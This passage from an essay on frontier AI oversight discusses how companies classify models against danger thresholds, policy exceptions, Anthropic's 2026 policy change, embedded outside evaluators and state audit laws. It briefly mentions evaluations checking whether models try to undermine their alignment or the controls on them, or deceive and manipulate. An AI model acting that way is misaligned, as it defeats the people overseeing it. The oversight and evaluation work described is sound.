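Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger safeguards to models they could not show were below a weapons threshold. A general rule would have to specify how much doubt is enough to require stronger safeguards. For example, one reviewer might estimate a 15% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, while another estimates 45%. Both would call for safeguards if the company had to act above 10%, and neither would if it had to act only above 50%, but they would disagree if the cutoff were 30%.

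A low cutoff therefore leads reviewers to agree on most doubtful models, but it does so by moving the threshold, not by making their estimates more accurate. That is reasonable if a missed danger would be much worse than an unnecessary safeguard. Two reviewers who estimated chances of 8% and 12% would still disagree under the 10% rule.

Burdensome requirements for a higher category also discourage honest classification. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026, because crossing a threshold under the old policy could have required very burdensome protections or even a pause.

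### Exceptions with public reasons

A company is more likely to classify a model honestly if it can openly request an exception. To request one, it would have to admit that the model was above the threshold, state which safeguard it wanted to omit, and publish its reasons. The federal referral route for research with children works somewhat like this, but the government makes the decision.

Anthropic's old policy had an exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain that the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Even so, many people thought Anthropic had firmly promised to pause.

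In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and relies on risk reports to explain why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund came to prefer this to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. But they worry that if Anthropic finds a risk unacceptable and still justifies a release in its report, people will react less than they would to a broken promise to pause. A company that approves its own exceptions can write a better justification.

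An outside decision-maker would be a stronger check if it had enough time and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for a mandatory government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the agency could keep up with every new model. Without a deadline, a long queue would give companies a reason to classify models too low, just as the wait for a federal referral may give review boards a reason to classify studies too low.

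### Outside assessors and audit laws

Companies have begun letting outsiders see more of their work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company started giving a team from METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

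However, Anthropic can redact confidential information. METR was allowed to say in its November assessment that Anthropic had done so, and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

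In November, OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. That gives them more freedom than METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

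Two of the projects have narrow aims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The group may explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. These projects could expose bad estimates, but neither group aims to classify a model against OpenAI's thresholds and compare the result with the company's own classification.

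Voluntary access also leaves a company free to choose its assessors. In a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator. The news site The Decoder reports that the framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent companies from picking the most lenient one. Assigning evaluators would remove one source of bias, though two evaluators could still interpret the same threshold differently. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI.

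The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois had passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could compare several of a company's threshold decisions and check whether it had applied the same standard to each. But if a company releases a new model every two months, most of those models will already be in use by the time the auditors examine the decisions.
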